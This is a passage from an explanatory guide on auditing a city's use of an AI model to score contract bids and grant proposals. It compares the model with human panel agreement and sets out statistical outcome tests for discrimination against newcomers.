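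Random assignment can also reveal something about the bids that lost. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) show how in *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?*, which returns to the Wisconsin trial. In the city's terms, let *G* be the number of bids in each half that would lead to a good contract if they won. Nobody knows *G*, but random assignment makes it the same in both halves, apart from chance. If the panel working alone awards 150 good contracts, it has missed *G* − 150 good bids. If the panel with the model awards 162, it has missed *G* − 162. The difference is:

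(*G* − 150) − (*G* − 162) = 12

The unknown *G* cancels out, so the auditor can estimate that the model prevented the rejection of 12 good bids without learning how any losing bid would have turned out. The same subtraction works for newcomers alone. If the panel awards them 50 good contracts without the model and 44 with it, the model has caused the panel to miss about six more good newcomers' bids. The method gives only the change in mistakes, so both procedures could still be missing hundreds of good bids. The agency also still has to define a good contract.

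The sample from one agency is again small. Good contracts make up 75% of one half and 81% of the other, but the 95% interval for the six-point difference runs from about −2 to 14 points. The city would need nearly four years of contracts to detect a difference of this size reliably, and longer for newcomers alone. Several cities using the same product could get an answer sooner by running the trial together.

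Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the risk score did not make the Wisconsin judge's bail decisions more accurate. They also estimated that the risk score and a large language model would each have done worse than the judge if used alone. No algorithm had decided any of the cases, so they had to rely on those in which the judge's decision revealed the outcome.

The city can make the same kind of estimate by having the model score every bid in the background. Suppose that in the 200 contracts decided by the panel alone, the model would have chosen the same winner 140 times, and 108 of those contracts went well. For the other 60, nobody knows how the model's choice would have performed. The model alone would have produced between 108 and 168 good contracts. The panel produced 150, so the model could have done better or worse. The city could narrow the range by letting the model decide some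 contracts by itself, but only if the law allows it and the agency accepts the risk.

The two halves of the trial can also contaminate each other. Evaluators who have seen the model's scores may apply what they learned when they later work without the model, which would make its measured effect too small. The agency can prevent this by assigning each panel only one of the two procedures. But with eight panels, the trial would then compare four with four, and one unusually strict panel could decide the result.

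## Comparing the system with human panels

In the trial described above, the model would have picked the panel's winner in 140 (70%) of the 200 contracts that the panel decided alone. A vendor could make this sound better by counting bids instead of contracts. When the model and the panel choose different winners, they agree on the three bids that both reject, so their agreement by bid is 88%. Picking winners at random would score 68% on the same measure.

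Even the plainer figure, agreement on 70% of contracts, is hard to interpret until the auditor finds out how often human panels agree with each other. If a second panel would have picked the first panel's winner 180 times, the model is a poor substitute for a panel, but if the second panel would have done so only 120 times, the model matches the first panel better than other humans do.

### How much human panels disagree

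The most direct method is to have two committees judge the same applications independently. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, did this in 2014 and 2021 with about a tenth of the papers submitted. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), who ran the first experiment as program chairs, describe it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*. They divided the reviewers at random into two groups and sent each of these papers to both. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report the larger 2021 experiment in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*. In that experiment, the committees didn't know that anyone else was reviewing the same papers.

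| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers reviewed twice | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected if both had decided at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |
| Correlation between the committees' average scores | 0.55 | 0.59 |

A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of scores rose and fell together perfectly, and 0 that they were unrelated. The committees did better than chance, but a rerun would have replaced about half of the accepted papers. The 2021 disagreement rate is also slightly too low, because it counts as agreement 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. Without those papers, the rate is 26.6%.

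Choices became more arbitrary as selection became stricter. If the 2021 conference had taken only the papers picked for talks and other special attention, one committee would have accepted 29 and the other 25, with three in common. The city accepts one bid in five, so it should expect more disagreement about winners than the disagreement rate for all bids suggests.

In *The Review Lottery*, Huang (2026) fitted a statistical model to public scores from ICLR, another machine-learning conference, to estimate the same quantity without duplicating any reviews. The model implied that two committees would disagree on 20–25% of papers, with no reliable trend between 2017 and 2025.

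Agreement on grant proposals can be lower still. For *Low Agreement among Reviewers Evaluating the Same NIH Grant Applications* (2018), Pier, Brauer and colleagues recreated the US National Institutes of Health's review process with 43 reviewers and 25 applications. They found no agreement on the applications' quality in either the scores or the written critiques. Reviewers didn't even agree on what score a given number of strengths and weaknesses should receive.

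The choice of applications probably contributed to this result, because all 25 were good enough to win funding eventually. Agreement depends on how much the applications differ as well as on how carefully people read them. If two reviewers' scores correlate at 0.24 across a full range of applications, the correlation would fall to about 0.07 in a narrower set where the variance from real differences was a quarter as large, even if the reviewers read just as carefully.

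Reviewers agree more often on weak applications than on strong ones. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (2016), Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson set a hypothetical funding cutoff and checked whether pairs of reviewers put each application on the same side of it. Pairs agreed on 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones. The overall agreement rate can therefore be high even when reviewers disagree about most of the likely winners.

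The largest recent dataset comes from four Norwegian funders. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, collected 134,991 reviews and estimated how much of the variation in scores reflected differences between applications. The share was 18% to 29% for a single reviewer, depending on the funder, and 50% to 65% for the average of all the reviewers on an application. By contrast, *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports generally very high agreement among the experts who judged proposals for a European Union fellowship scheme. Because agreement varies so much between programs, the city has to measure it among its own evaluators.

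### Language models scoring UK grant proposals

Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, made this comparison on 2,267 applications to two UK research councils, one for the social sciences and one for engineering and physical sciences. The applications came from four open funding calls in 2023. Outside experts scored each one from 1 to 6, and members of the funding panel then scored the shortlisted applications from 0 to 10.

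The researchers tested six open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Each model scored the applications on the councils' published criteria. For the four Gemma models, the researchers averaged the scores from ten differently worded prompts.

The models gave higher scores than the experts and used a narrower range. In the first engineering call, for example, the standard deviation of the average scores was 0.82 for the experts and 0.29 for the best model, Gemma 3 27B. The researchers therefore compared rankings rather than checking whether the scores matched. They used rank correlations, which are 1 when two people or models put all the applications in the same order.

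| Human scores | Gemma 3 27B's correlation with them | Correlation between two humans |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the outside reviewers | 0.26 | – |
| Individual outside reviewers | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Average of the panel members | 0.17 | – |
| Individual panel members | 0.14 | 0.38 |

The best model did slightly worse than another reviewer when compared against the outside reviewers. It did much worse against the panel members, but that comparison is unfair to the model. Before giving their own scores, panel members had read the outside reviewers' scores and comments, which the model was not given, so the panel members' scores were not independent of each other.

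If the experts' average score were correct, the model would pick the better of two proposals 57% to 61% of the time, depending on the call. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

The models were also at a disadvantage because they saw only the "vision" and "approach" sections, although the criteria also covered the team, the budget, ethics and data management. The applications had to stay in a secure system with no internet access, so the study used small and medium-sized models that were far from the strongest available in 2026. The study is good evidence about what a funder could do cheaply on its own machines, but the city can't use it to judge how well a leading commercial model would rank bids.

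### The reliability ceiling

The reliability ceiling is the highest correlation with human scores that any scorer could reach, given how much the humans disagree with each other. That ceiling is below 1 here, so a correlation of 0.26 is closer to the best possible result than a comparison with 1 suggests.

Suppose each reviewer's score is the sum of a judgment that all the reviewers share and a personal component that nobody else shares. If scores have a variance of 1 and any two reviewers correlate at *r*, the shared judgment has a variance of *r* and the personal component has 1 − *r*. Averaging *k* reviewers leaves the shared judgment intact and divides the variance of the personal component by *k*. The average therefore has this variance:

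*V* = *r* + (1 − *r*) ÷ *k*

A perfect scorer would report the shared judgment exactly. Its correlation with the average, which is the ceiling, would be:

ceiling = √(*r* ÷ *V*)

One more human reviewer would add a personal component of their own, so their correlation with the average would be lower:

one more human = *r* ÷ √*V*

With three reviewers whose scores correlate at 0.24, *V* is 0.24 + 0.76 ÷ 3, or 0.493. The ceiling is √(0.24 ÷ 0.493), or 0.70, and a fourth human reviewer would reach a correlation of 0.24 ÷ √0.493, or 0.34.

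| Reviewers in the average | Perfect scorer | One more human |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.34 |
| 6 | 0.81 | 0.40 |

The UK applications usually had between two and six reviews, so the ceiling for the model's correlation of 0.26 was between 0.62 and 0.81. Dividing 0.26 by 0.70, near the middle of that range, gives an estimate of the model's correlation with the reviewers' shared judgment, a little under 0.4. Dividing its correlation with individual reviewers by their ceiling (0.19 ÷ 0.49) gives nearly the same answer. A single human reviewer would score 0.49 on this measure, so the model fell moderately short of another human and far short of a perfect scorer.

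The calculation assumes that reviewers are interchangeable, that their personal components are unrelated and equally large, and that no reviewer has seen another's score. The last assumption doesn't hold for the UK panel members, so an auditor shouldn't calculate a ceiling from their 0.38. The formulas are also designed for ordinary correlations, so they are only approximate for the rank correlations that Thelwall and colleagues report.

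A "perfect" scorer in this sense is perfect only at predicting what reviewers like these agree on, including any bias they share.

The ceiling also helps an auditor spot implausibly high results. Suppose a vendor reports that its model's scores correlate at 0.9 with the average scores of three evaluators, whose own scores correlate with each other at only 0.24. In a large sample, chance is unlikely to explain this. The auditor should check whether the model was trained on those same evaluator scores, or whether the evaluators saw the model's scores before giving theirs.

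### Testing the model against a left-out panel member

The ceiling puts a model's score in context but doesn't show whether the model is good enough to replace a person. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a yes-or-no test for this. It needs at least three people who have each judged the same 50 to 100 items.

In the city's case, evaluators A, B and C might score 100 bids. The auditor sets A aside and checks, for each bid, whether the model's score or A's score is closer to the scores from B and C. Ties count for both. Suppose the model is at least as close as A on 62 bids, and A is at least as close as the model on 58. The auditor then runs this test:

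*t* = (*d* − *ε*) ÷ (*s* ÷ √*n*)

Here *d* is A's rate minus the model's (0.58 − 0.62 = −0.04), *s* is the standard deviation of the bid-by-bid differences (about 0.90), and *n* is 100. The allowance *ε* is included because a model costs less than a person. Calderon and colleagues use 0.2 when the humans are experts, 0.15 for other skilled people and 0.1 for casual online workers. With 0.2, *t* is −2.7 and the *p*-value is about 0.004, so the model wins against A. The auditor repeats the test for B and C and corrects for having run three tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the evaluators, in this case two of the three.

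If the allowance *ε* were zero, the same 100 bids would give a *p*-value of about 0.33, and the model would not have beaten A. With *ε* at 0.2 and enough bids, a model could pass even if it matched B and C less often than A does. The city should therefore set the allowance in the audit plan and justify it. Saving evaluators' time may be a good reason to accept slightly worse scores for a research dataset, but a bidder who loses a contract doesn't benefit from the time saved.

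Calderon and colleagues warn that someone could also help a model pass by comparing it with weak human evaluators. They want researchers to report how well the evaluators agreed with each other and, when agreement was low, to use more items and an allowance below 0.1.

Their test works best when the same people judge all the items, which is rarely practical for grants or contracts. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. The procedure repeatedly draws a random sample of items, takes three human scores for each, and replaces one of the three with the model's. The model passes if agreement within the mixed panels is almost as high as within the all-human panels. By default, replacing the human may increase disagreement by at most 10%. For example, if the humans' agreement is 0.40 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, their disagreement is 0.60. The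 mixed panels' disagreement may then be at most 0.66, so their agreement must be reliably above 0.34.

Omar and colleagues tried this with 18 models on 20 datasets. With each model using its best prompting method, the models passed in 95 of 201 combinations. The result depended heavily on the task, and no model passed on a dataset about how persuasive arguments are. One image dataset had known correct labels, so the researchers could check the test. Eight of the nine setups that were at least as accurate as the humans passed, and none of the 36 less accurate setups did.

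Neither version of the test is much use when humans barely agree. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a model that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1. They recommend running the test only if agreement is at least 0.2. If agreement among the city's evaluators is lower than that, the agency should clarify its criteria before testing whether a model can apply them.

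### Why agreement is not fairness

Calderon and colleagues prove that a model does best on their test by always giving the average of the human scores, or the majority's answer if the humans are choosing between categories. If the majority is prejudiced, the best-scoring model will therefore reproduce that prejudice.

The best-known example of alleged bias in a grant panel is the Swedish Medical Research Council's scoring of applicants for postdoctoral fellowships. *Nepotism and sexism in peer-review* (Wennerås and Wold, 1997) found that women had to be substantially more productive than men to receive the same score. If this is right, an auditor in 1994 who tested a model by its agreement with the panel would have given the highest rating to a model that penalized women.

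The finding is disputed. Sandström (2024), in *Reproducibility*, checked the data against the original assessment sheets and reported several errors and questionable steps. After normalizing the scores, he found a disadvantage for men. Either result is a problem for the auditor, because a panel that is unfair to either sex is a bad standard of fairness.

In March 2026, Sandström and Thelwall had several open-weight language models score 142 of the same applications (*Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*). The models' scores correlated with the experts' at 0.22 on average and 0.33 at most. For 26 applications that two panels had judged, the panels' scores correlated at 0.62, though with so few cases the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.8.

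These numbers don't measure whether the models treated women fairly. The researchers had removed the applicants' personal details, so the models had little chance to discriminate by sex. Removing those details may also have lowered the models' agreement with the panel. If the panel favored one sex, a model given each applicant's sex could have predicted the panel's scores better by reproducing that preference.

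Two other results suggest that the models were not judging the science as a reviewer would. The models did about as well with only the title and summary as with the full proposal, and Sandström and Thelwall conclude that the scores are "pattern-based guesses". The models' scores also agreed more with each other (0.34) than with the experts' scores. Agreement among several models is therefore weaker evidence about a proposal than agreement among the same number of independent evaluators.

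Cortes and Lawrence point out that consistent decisions can still be wrong, as they would have been if both NeurIPS committees had accepted papers according to the number of references. They add that some inconsistency can be useful when errors are inevitable, because it keeps one type of paper from losing every time. If one human panel underrates a firm, the next may rate it more favorably, but if the city's model underrates the firm, it will probably do so in every competition the firm enters.

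### Using a model to screen out weak applications

Some funders want a model to remove hopeless applications and leave the rest to people. This is a more promising use because people agree more about weak applications than strong ones. However, an applicant who is wrongly screened out gets no further review, whereas a panel can still reject a weak application that gets through.

The Spanish foundation la Caixa designed its screening with this risk in mind. As Sandström and Thelwall describe it, language models pick out the lowest-scoring proposals, and two human experts give each of these a quick review. The foundation rejects a proposal only if both experts agree with the models that it is weak. All others receive three detailed reviews. The saving so far has been small.

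An Indian study shows what could happen without such a safeguard. *Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding* (Nagarajappa, Koley and colleagues, 2026) compared two screening methods on 959 proposals to a national funding program. A committee had sent 323 of them to expert review. A simple keyword-list method kept 255 of these (79%), while an unnamed language model kept only 148 (46%).

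The language model agreed with the committee on 72% of all proposals, only slightly more than the 66% it would have scored by rejecting every proposal. Overall accuracy can hide how many good applications a screening tool rejects, so the auditor should report the share of good applications lost.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the model. The researchers combined it with fixed rules that excluded proposals containing certain phrases, and the combination let through 244 proposals, against 370 for the keyword method. A stricter screen will lose more good proposals whatever technology it uses. The study also treats one committee's choices as the truth. At NeurIPS in 2021, if the two committees had accepted a similar share of papers (34%), each would have kept only 57% of the other's choices. By that standard, the model's 46% is not so bad. But checking whether a proposal fits a funding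 call should be easier than judging a scientific paper, and the keyword method achieved much closer agreement, at 79%.

The city can test a proposed screen on bids that human panels judged before the model was in use. Suppose the panels had awarded 150 contracts to newcomers and 250 to incumbents, and the screen would have removed 15 of the newcomers' winning bids and 10 of the incumbents'. That is 10% of the newcomers' winning bids but only 4% of the incumbents', a difference that chance alone would rarely produce. An auditor who reported only that the screen would have kept 94% of all winning bids would miss this difference.

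Thelwall and colleagues suggest several other uses, such as replacing one of the outside reviewers or flagging proposals that all the humans may have misjudged. Sandström and Thelwall also propose letting a model break ties. A partial lottery seems safer, because any bias in the model would favor the same kind of applicant in every tie.

### When the panel sees the model's score

All of these comparisons require human scores that the model hasn't influenced. People who see a number before making their own estimate often stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. If the city's officials read the model's score first, their agreement with it may show only that they trusted it.

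Even a modest shift by evaluators toward the model's scores can greatly increase measured agreement. Suppose two evaluators' own opinions correlate at 0.24 with each other and at 0.19 with the model, as in the UK data, and the model's scores are as spread out as theirs. If each evaluator moves 30% of the way toward the model's score, their correlation with each other rises to 0.44 and their correlation with the model rises to 0.53. The agency could then report that the model agrees with its experts and that the experts have become more consistent, although nobody's judgment has improved.

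The best evidence on how far reviewers change their scores concerns the influence of other people's opinions, not a model's. Huang summarizes studies of scientific conferences in which reviewers shifted toward their colleagues' scores after seeing them. At ICLR, disagreement fell by about 9–10% between the first and final scores. A large randomized trial found no sign that whoever opened the discussion had extra influence, so reviewers seem to adjust to each other instead of following whoever speaks first. The UK panel members also agreed with each other more than the outside reviewers did, possibly because the panel members had read the outside reviews. Thelwall and colleagues suggest that panel members may also interpret the scale more consistently.

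Reviewers sometimes change their work in response to a model. ICLR offered reviewers a language model's comments on their completed reviews, and 27% of those who accepted the feedback then revised their reviews, according to Sandström and Thelwall. In contrast, the Wisconsin judge's decisions barely changed when a risk score was available. The city can't assume that its officials will respond like either the reviewers or the judge.

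A randomized trial can measure how seeing the model's scores changes a panel's choices. When the panel worked without the scores, it chose the model's preferred bid in 140 of 200 contracts. If panels that see the scores choose it in 180 of 200, the scores have probably changed about 40 awards. Some of those changes may be improvements, for example if the model flagged a safety plan that the panel had missed. The auditor should therefore read the panel's reasons before calling the changes errors.

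Outside a trial, the simplest protection is to have each official enter a score before the software shows the model's. The agency should keep both the original and the final score. An official who never changes a score may be ignoring the model. If an official always changes the score to match the model's, that official isn't judging independently, as federal purchasing rules, among others, require.

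### Choosing the panel and examining the disagreements

The panel should consist of people who had no part in the awards under review and haven't seen the model's scores. At least three of them should score each bid separately, before any discussion. If the audit plan treats company names as irrelevant, the auditor should remove them from the bids. Some panel members should have experience outside the city's usual suppliers, because people who have always worked with the same firms may share a preference for how those firms write.

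Choosing more specialized evaluators won't necessarily produce more agreement. Hesselberg and colleagues expected hand-picked experts to agree more than general panel members, but the experts disagreed about 15% more, relative to the average. Reviewers who had to examine an application in depth disagreed about 6% less. Replacing unusually strict or generous reviewers would also help little, since stable differences between reviewers explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. The researchers think clearer criteria and more structured forms are more likely to help, though only a little.

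The bids should cover the full range of quality, or the panel's agreement will look artificially low. The auditor should also report agreement separately for the top two bids on each contract, because most awards are decided between them. If those two bids are close in quality, the evaluators may agree with each other little more often than they would by chance, and the same may be true of the model's agreement with the evaluators.

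A panel large enough to run the alternative annotator test may be too small to measure agreement precisely. With 100 bids, a correlation of 0.24 between two evaluators has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.05 to 0.42, so the auditor couldn't tell whether a model with a correlation of 0.19 was worse than, better than or the same as another human. With 300 bids, the interval would still run from 0.13 to 0.34. At four hours per bid, three evaluators would need 3,600 hours in total to score 300 bids.

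The auditor can learn more about fairness by looking at the disagreements than by measuring the agreement more precisely. The model and the panel chose different winners in 60 of the 200 contracts. Suppose they split as follows:

| | Contracts |
|---|---|
| Panel chose a newcomer, model chose an incumbent | 20 |
| Panel chose an incumbent, model chose a newcomer | 10 |
| Both chose newcomers, or both chose incumbents | 30 |

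The model would have given newcomers ten fewer contracts than the panel did. If the first two rows had been 15 and 15, the model would have given newcomers as many contracts as the panel did, and the two would still have agreed 70% of the time. If disagreements were equally likely to favor either group, a split at least as lopsided as 20 to 10 would occur by chance about one time in ten, so the auditor would want more contracts before drawing a conclusion.

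The table also doesn't show whether the panel favored newcomers or the model favored incumbents. To investigate, the auditor can give new evaluators both bids for each of the 30 contracts in the first two rows, with the names removed and without saying which bid the panel or the model chose. If, for example, the new evaluators prefer the newcomer's bid in 16 of the 20 contracts that the panel gave to newcomers, the auditor should compare the model's written reasons for those 16 bids with the bids, as in the random review of losing bids, to separate the model's misreadings from disagreements about how much local experience should count.

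## Comparing how the selected applicants turn out

If a panel and a model share a bias, comparing their choices won't reveal it. The auditor can look instead at what happened after the awards. The economist Gary Becker proposed what is now called an outcome test, in which the auditor compares how the selected members of different groups turn out to infer whether they faced the same standard. If a bank lends to Black applicants only when they are exceptionally likely to repay, its Black borrowers should repay more often than its white borrowers. The test was meant to work even if one group is less creditworthy on average for reasons the auditor can't observe.

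The test needs an outcome that represents merit. Suppose for now that the city cares only about on-time delivery, that its delivery records are accurate, and that winning doesn't change a firm's chance of delivering on time.

### Why averages mislead

Becker's reasoning applies to marginal winners, not to the average winner. Suppose the city's model knows each bid's chance of on-time delivery, and every bid above a pass mark wins. (In reality the best of five bids wins, so the bar varies between contracts.)

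| | Newcomers' 120 winners | Newcomers' average | Incumbents' 280 winners | Incumbents' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bar of 70% for everyone | 60 at 70%, 60 at 80% | 75% | 80 at 70%, 200 at 95% | 87.9% |
| Newcomers' bar raised to 80% | 120 at 80% | 80% | 80 at 70%, 200 at 95% | 87.9% |

In the first row, the model treats everyone alike, but the selected newcomers do worse on average than the other selected applicants. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, and an auditor who compared averages would wrongly conclude that newcomers had faced a lower bar.

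In the second row, newcomers need an 80% chance of on-time delivery and incumbents need only 70%. (This version of the city has more newcomers at 80%, to keep the number of wins at 120.) The model is discriminating against newcomers, but their average is still 7.9 points lower. The auditor would therefore wrongly conclude that the model favored them, and would become more confident of this with more data.

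The averages mislead because they include 200 strong incumbents who would have cleared either bar. Economists call this problem inframarginality. Comparing only the marginal winners gives the right answer in both rows, with 70% against 70% in the first and 80% against 70% in the second. Even with this comparison, an auditor using one year of contracts would detect the ten-point difference only about one time in three, and would need about three years of contracts to detect it reliably.

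Adding selection rates to the averages doesn't solve the problem. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, show this with two hypothetical groups of drivers whom police may search for drugs or weapons. The group with the lower search threshold is treated worse, because officers search its members on weaker evidence. Police search 71% of red drivers and find something in 39% of those searches. They search 64% of blue drivers and find something in 44%. These figures fit a city where officers search red drivers at a 30% chance of guilt and blue drivers at 35%, so red drivers are treated worse. The figures fit equally well if the threshold for blue drivers is instead 25%, which would make blue drivers the ones treated worse.

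### Finding marginal winners from the model's scores

An auditor can use a model's scores to see how close each applicant came to the cutoff, but when auditing a human official, usually has to guess which cases were marginal.

Yu and Saint-Jacques (2022), in *Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace*, used such scores to audit an old version of InstaJob, a LinkedIn algorithm that notifies members about new jobs. Both worked for LinkedIn at the time. The algorithm predicted whether a member would apply and whether a recruiter would then pay attention to the application, and it notified everyone whose score passed a threshold. Yu and Saint-Jacques divided the notified members into ten bands by score and compared men and women in the lowest band, adjusting for any remaining differences in score.

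Men in that band had better outcomes than women with similar scores, so the algorithm had in effect set a higher bar for men. Yu and Saint-Jacques estimated that if LinkedIn corrected the scores and sent the same number of notifications for each job, more would go to men and fewer to women, and the total outcome would rise by almost 1%.

A narrow band may contain too few people to compare, but widening it adds strong applicants, which brings back some of the inframarginality problem.

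The city has no common pass mark, but its auditor can look at close contests. Suppose the model unfairly takes two points off every newcomer's score. In a close contest between a newcomer and an incumbent, the newcomer is then about two points better, whoever wins. The auditor can compare how contracts narrowly won by newcomers turned out with how those narrowly won by incumbents did, provided the jobs are similarly difficult. Partial lotteries would also supply close cases, since only near-equal bids enter the draw.

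### Estimating the bar without scores

If nobody recorded scores, the auditor can try to estimate each group's bar with a statistical model. Simoiu and colleagues developed one called the threshold test. They assume that an officer who stops a driver accurately estimates the chance that the driver is carrying something illegal, and searches if that chance exceeds a bar that may depend on the driver's race and the police department. They also assume that these chances vary across drivers according to a beta distribution, a curve that can be bell-like or skewed.

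Each group in each department then has three unknowns: the bar, the average chance of guilt, and how much that chance varies. The records give only two figures, the search rate and the share of searches that succeed. To reduce the number of unknowns, Simoiu and colleagues assume that the average and the variation each combine one component for the driver's race with one for the department. With four racial groups and 100 departments, there are then 606 unknowns and 800 observed rates.

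They applied the test to 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina between 2009 and 2014.

| Drivers | Share searched | Searches that found something | Estimated bar for a search |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% |

The threshold test estimated similar bars for Asian and white drivers, although an ordinary outcome test would suggest discrimination against Asian drivers because searches of them succeeded less often. In Raleigh, 13% of searches of white drivers succeeded, against 16% for Black drivers, so the ordinary test would suggest that police discriminated against white drivers. The threshold test gave the opposite result, with an estimated bar of 9% for white drivers and 6% for Black drivers. This may be because officers more often reported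 seeing suspected contraband when they stopped Black drivers, which made some of those searches easy decisions.

To check whether the test would raise false alarms, Simoiu and colleagues replaced race with the day of the week and then with the season. The estimated bars barely differed across days or seasons. However, the test could still mistake a legitimate difference for discrimination if, for example, officers used a lower bar when they suspected more serious crimes and suspected one group of such crimes more often.

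Goel, one of the test's inventors, later acknowledged with a coauthor that its results are sensitive to the exact form of the model and that the data alone don't determine them. The problem would be worse for the city than for North Carolina, because with one agency and two groups the city would have six unknowns and only four observed rates. Adding other cities wouldn't help enough, because with only two groups there are always two more unknowns than rates. The answer would therefore depend partly on what the statistician assumed at the start.

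### Requiring selection and success rates to agree

*A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2024), the paper in which Goel made that criticism, proposes a much simpler test. The test indicates a higher bar for a group only if its members are selected less often and those selected do better.

Suppose newcomers do not face a higher bar than incumbents. If their bids are generally at least as strong as incumbents' bids, they should win at least as often. If their bids are generally weaker, their winners should do no better than the incumbents who win. So if newcomers win less often and their winners do better, the bar must be higher for them.

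For the proof to hold, "generally stronger" must mean that as the chance of success *r* rises, the newcomers' share of the bids with that chance, P(newcomer | *r*), moves in only one direction. This condition can fail when one group is much easier to judge than the other. In Gaebler and Goel's example, a lender applies the same 50% bar to two groups but can tell good risks from bad more easily in one of them. It approves 38% of that group and 50% of the other, and the approved borrowers repay 67% and 62% of the time, respectively, so the test would wrongly find discrimination.

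Gaebler and Goel checked the assumption on data about online loans, law students, criminal defendants and police stops. It held approximately in all four, and in simulations based on these data the test was nearly always right when it was conclusive. They could only estimate the risks, partly because some outcomes were missing. The city should be cautious about the assumption, because its model has long records for incumbents and may assess them more accurately.

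Gaebler and Goel applied the test to 2.8 million stops by 56 California police agencies in 2022. It indicated discrimination against Black people by 33 agencies and against Hispanic people by 32. Nearly all the other results were inconclusive. The ordinary outcome test would have suggested that about a third of the agencies discriminated against white people relative to Black people. They consider this implausible, given earlier research on policing.

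For the city, the test is inconclusive with the newcomers' bar at either 70% or 80%, because newcomers win less often but their winners also do worse on average. Even if the newcomers' bar were 85%, 15 points above the incumbents' bar, and all 120 of their winners only just met it, their average would still be below 87.9%. The test rarely indicates discrimination where there is none, provided its assumption roughly holds, but it can miss serious discrimination, so an agency shouldn't present an inconclusive result as a pass.

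### Testing a ranked list

Some systems rank applicants without applying a pass mark. If a ranking puts the best candidates first, nobody should be able to improve it by systematically swapping members of different groups. Roth, Saint-Jacques and Yu (2021), in *An Outcome Test of Discrimination for Ranked Lists*, turn this into a test. For any two positions *a* and *b*, with *a* higher, and for any combination of groups in those positions, the outcomes *Y* should satisfy:

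average of (*Y*ₐ − *Y*ᵦ) ≥ 0

Checking neighboring positions is enough, because if first place is at least as good as second, and second is at least as good as third, then first is at least as good as third.

Roth and colleagues tried the test on InstaJob, using its scores to rank the top 11 notified candidates for each of about 193,000 jobs. When a woman ranked immediately above a man, the man had the better average outcome in all ten pairs of neighboring positions, and eight of these differences were statistically significant. When a man ranked immediately above a woman, he also did better on average, as expected from his higher rank. The scores led to the same conclusion, so the test had correctly detected a bias. An outsider without the scores could have found it from the ranking and the outcomes.

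The test can miss a small bias. If the first candidate is usually much better than the second, the model can penalize the second group slightly without putting any pair in the wrong order. Longer lists reduce this problem because neighboring candidates tend to be closer in quality.

Position can also affect the outcome, since people click more on whatever appears first. If an experiment shows that the higher position multiplies a candidate's clicks by 1 + *γ*, the auditor should compare *Y*ₐ with (1 + *γ*)*Y*ᵦ. The city can't use the ranked-list test on its contracts, because only the top bid produces an outcome. A grant funder that ranks 100 proposals and funds 30 could use the test to compare adjacent proposals among the 30.

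### When a model judges groups accurately but unequally

Equal results at the margin don't prove that the system ignored group membership. Suppose newcomers finish late more often, and the model lowers each newcomer's predicted chance of finishing on time by exactly the right amount. A newcomer then loses to an incumbent with an otherwise identical bid, but the marginal winners from both groups finish on time 70% of the time.

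Economists call this accurate statistical discrimination. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) explains that outcome tests at the margin don't capture it, but experiments with paired applications do. According to *What Marginal Outcome Tests Can Tell Us About Racially Biased Decision-Making*, marginal outcome tests can still detect a decision-maker who departs from an accurate ranking because of prejudice or a false stereotype. So if the city's rules forbid using a firm's newcomer status, the auditor also needs the name-swap test.

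A model can also pass by ignoring useful evidence. Suppose half the newcomers have a 90% chance of delivering on time and half have a 40% chance, and references from other cities show which group each newcomer is in. A model that doesn't read the references would give every newcomer a 65% chance. That is correct on average, but if applicants needed at least 70% to win, no newcomer would be selected, and the auditor would have no newcomers' outcomes to examine.

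### Using randomly assigned decision-makers

Some courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges are more lenient than others. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021) use this to measure all discrimination, including accurate statistical discrimination. They compare how often New York City judges released white and Black defendants who, if released, would have been the same in whether they missed court or were arrested again before trial.

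Nobody knows how detained defendants would have behaved if released. Because cases are randomly assigned, each judge's defendants are typical of all defendants, so the misconduct rate for a judge who released nearly everyone would be close to the rate for all defendants. No such judge exists, so Arnold and colleagues look at how misconduct rates among released defendants change as judges get more lenient, and extend the trend to a judge who releases everyone.

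The same idea could work for a grant scheme that assigns applications to panels at random. If the most lenient panels' results suggest that 60% of newcomers' projects would succeed, the auditor can calculate how often any other panel accepts good ones:

share of good projects accepted = selection rate × success rate ÷ share of all projects that are good

Assume that 60% of the projects proposed by newcomers, and 60% of those proposed by incumbents, are good. If a panel accepts 40% of newcomers' applications and 75% of those succeed, it has accepted half of the newcomers' good projects (0.40 × 0.75 ÷ 0.60). If it accepts 50% of incumbents' applications and 84% of those succeed, it has accepted 70% of the incumbents' good projects. The auditor can then make the equality-of-opportunity comparison that missing outcomes normally rule out.

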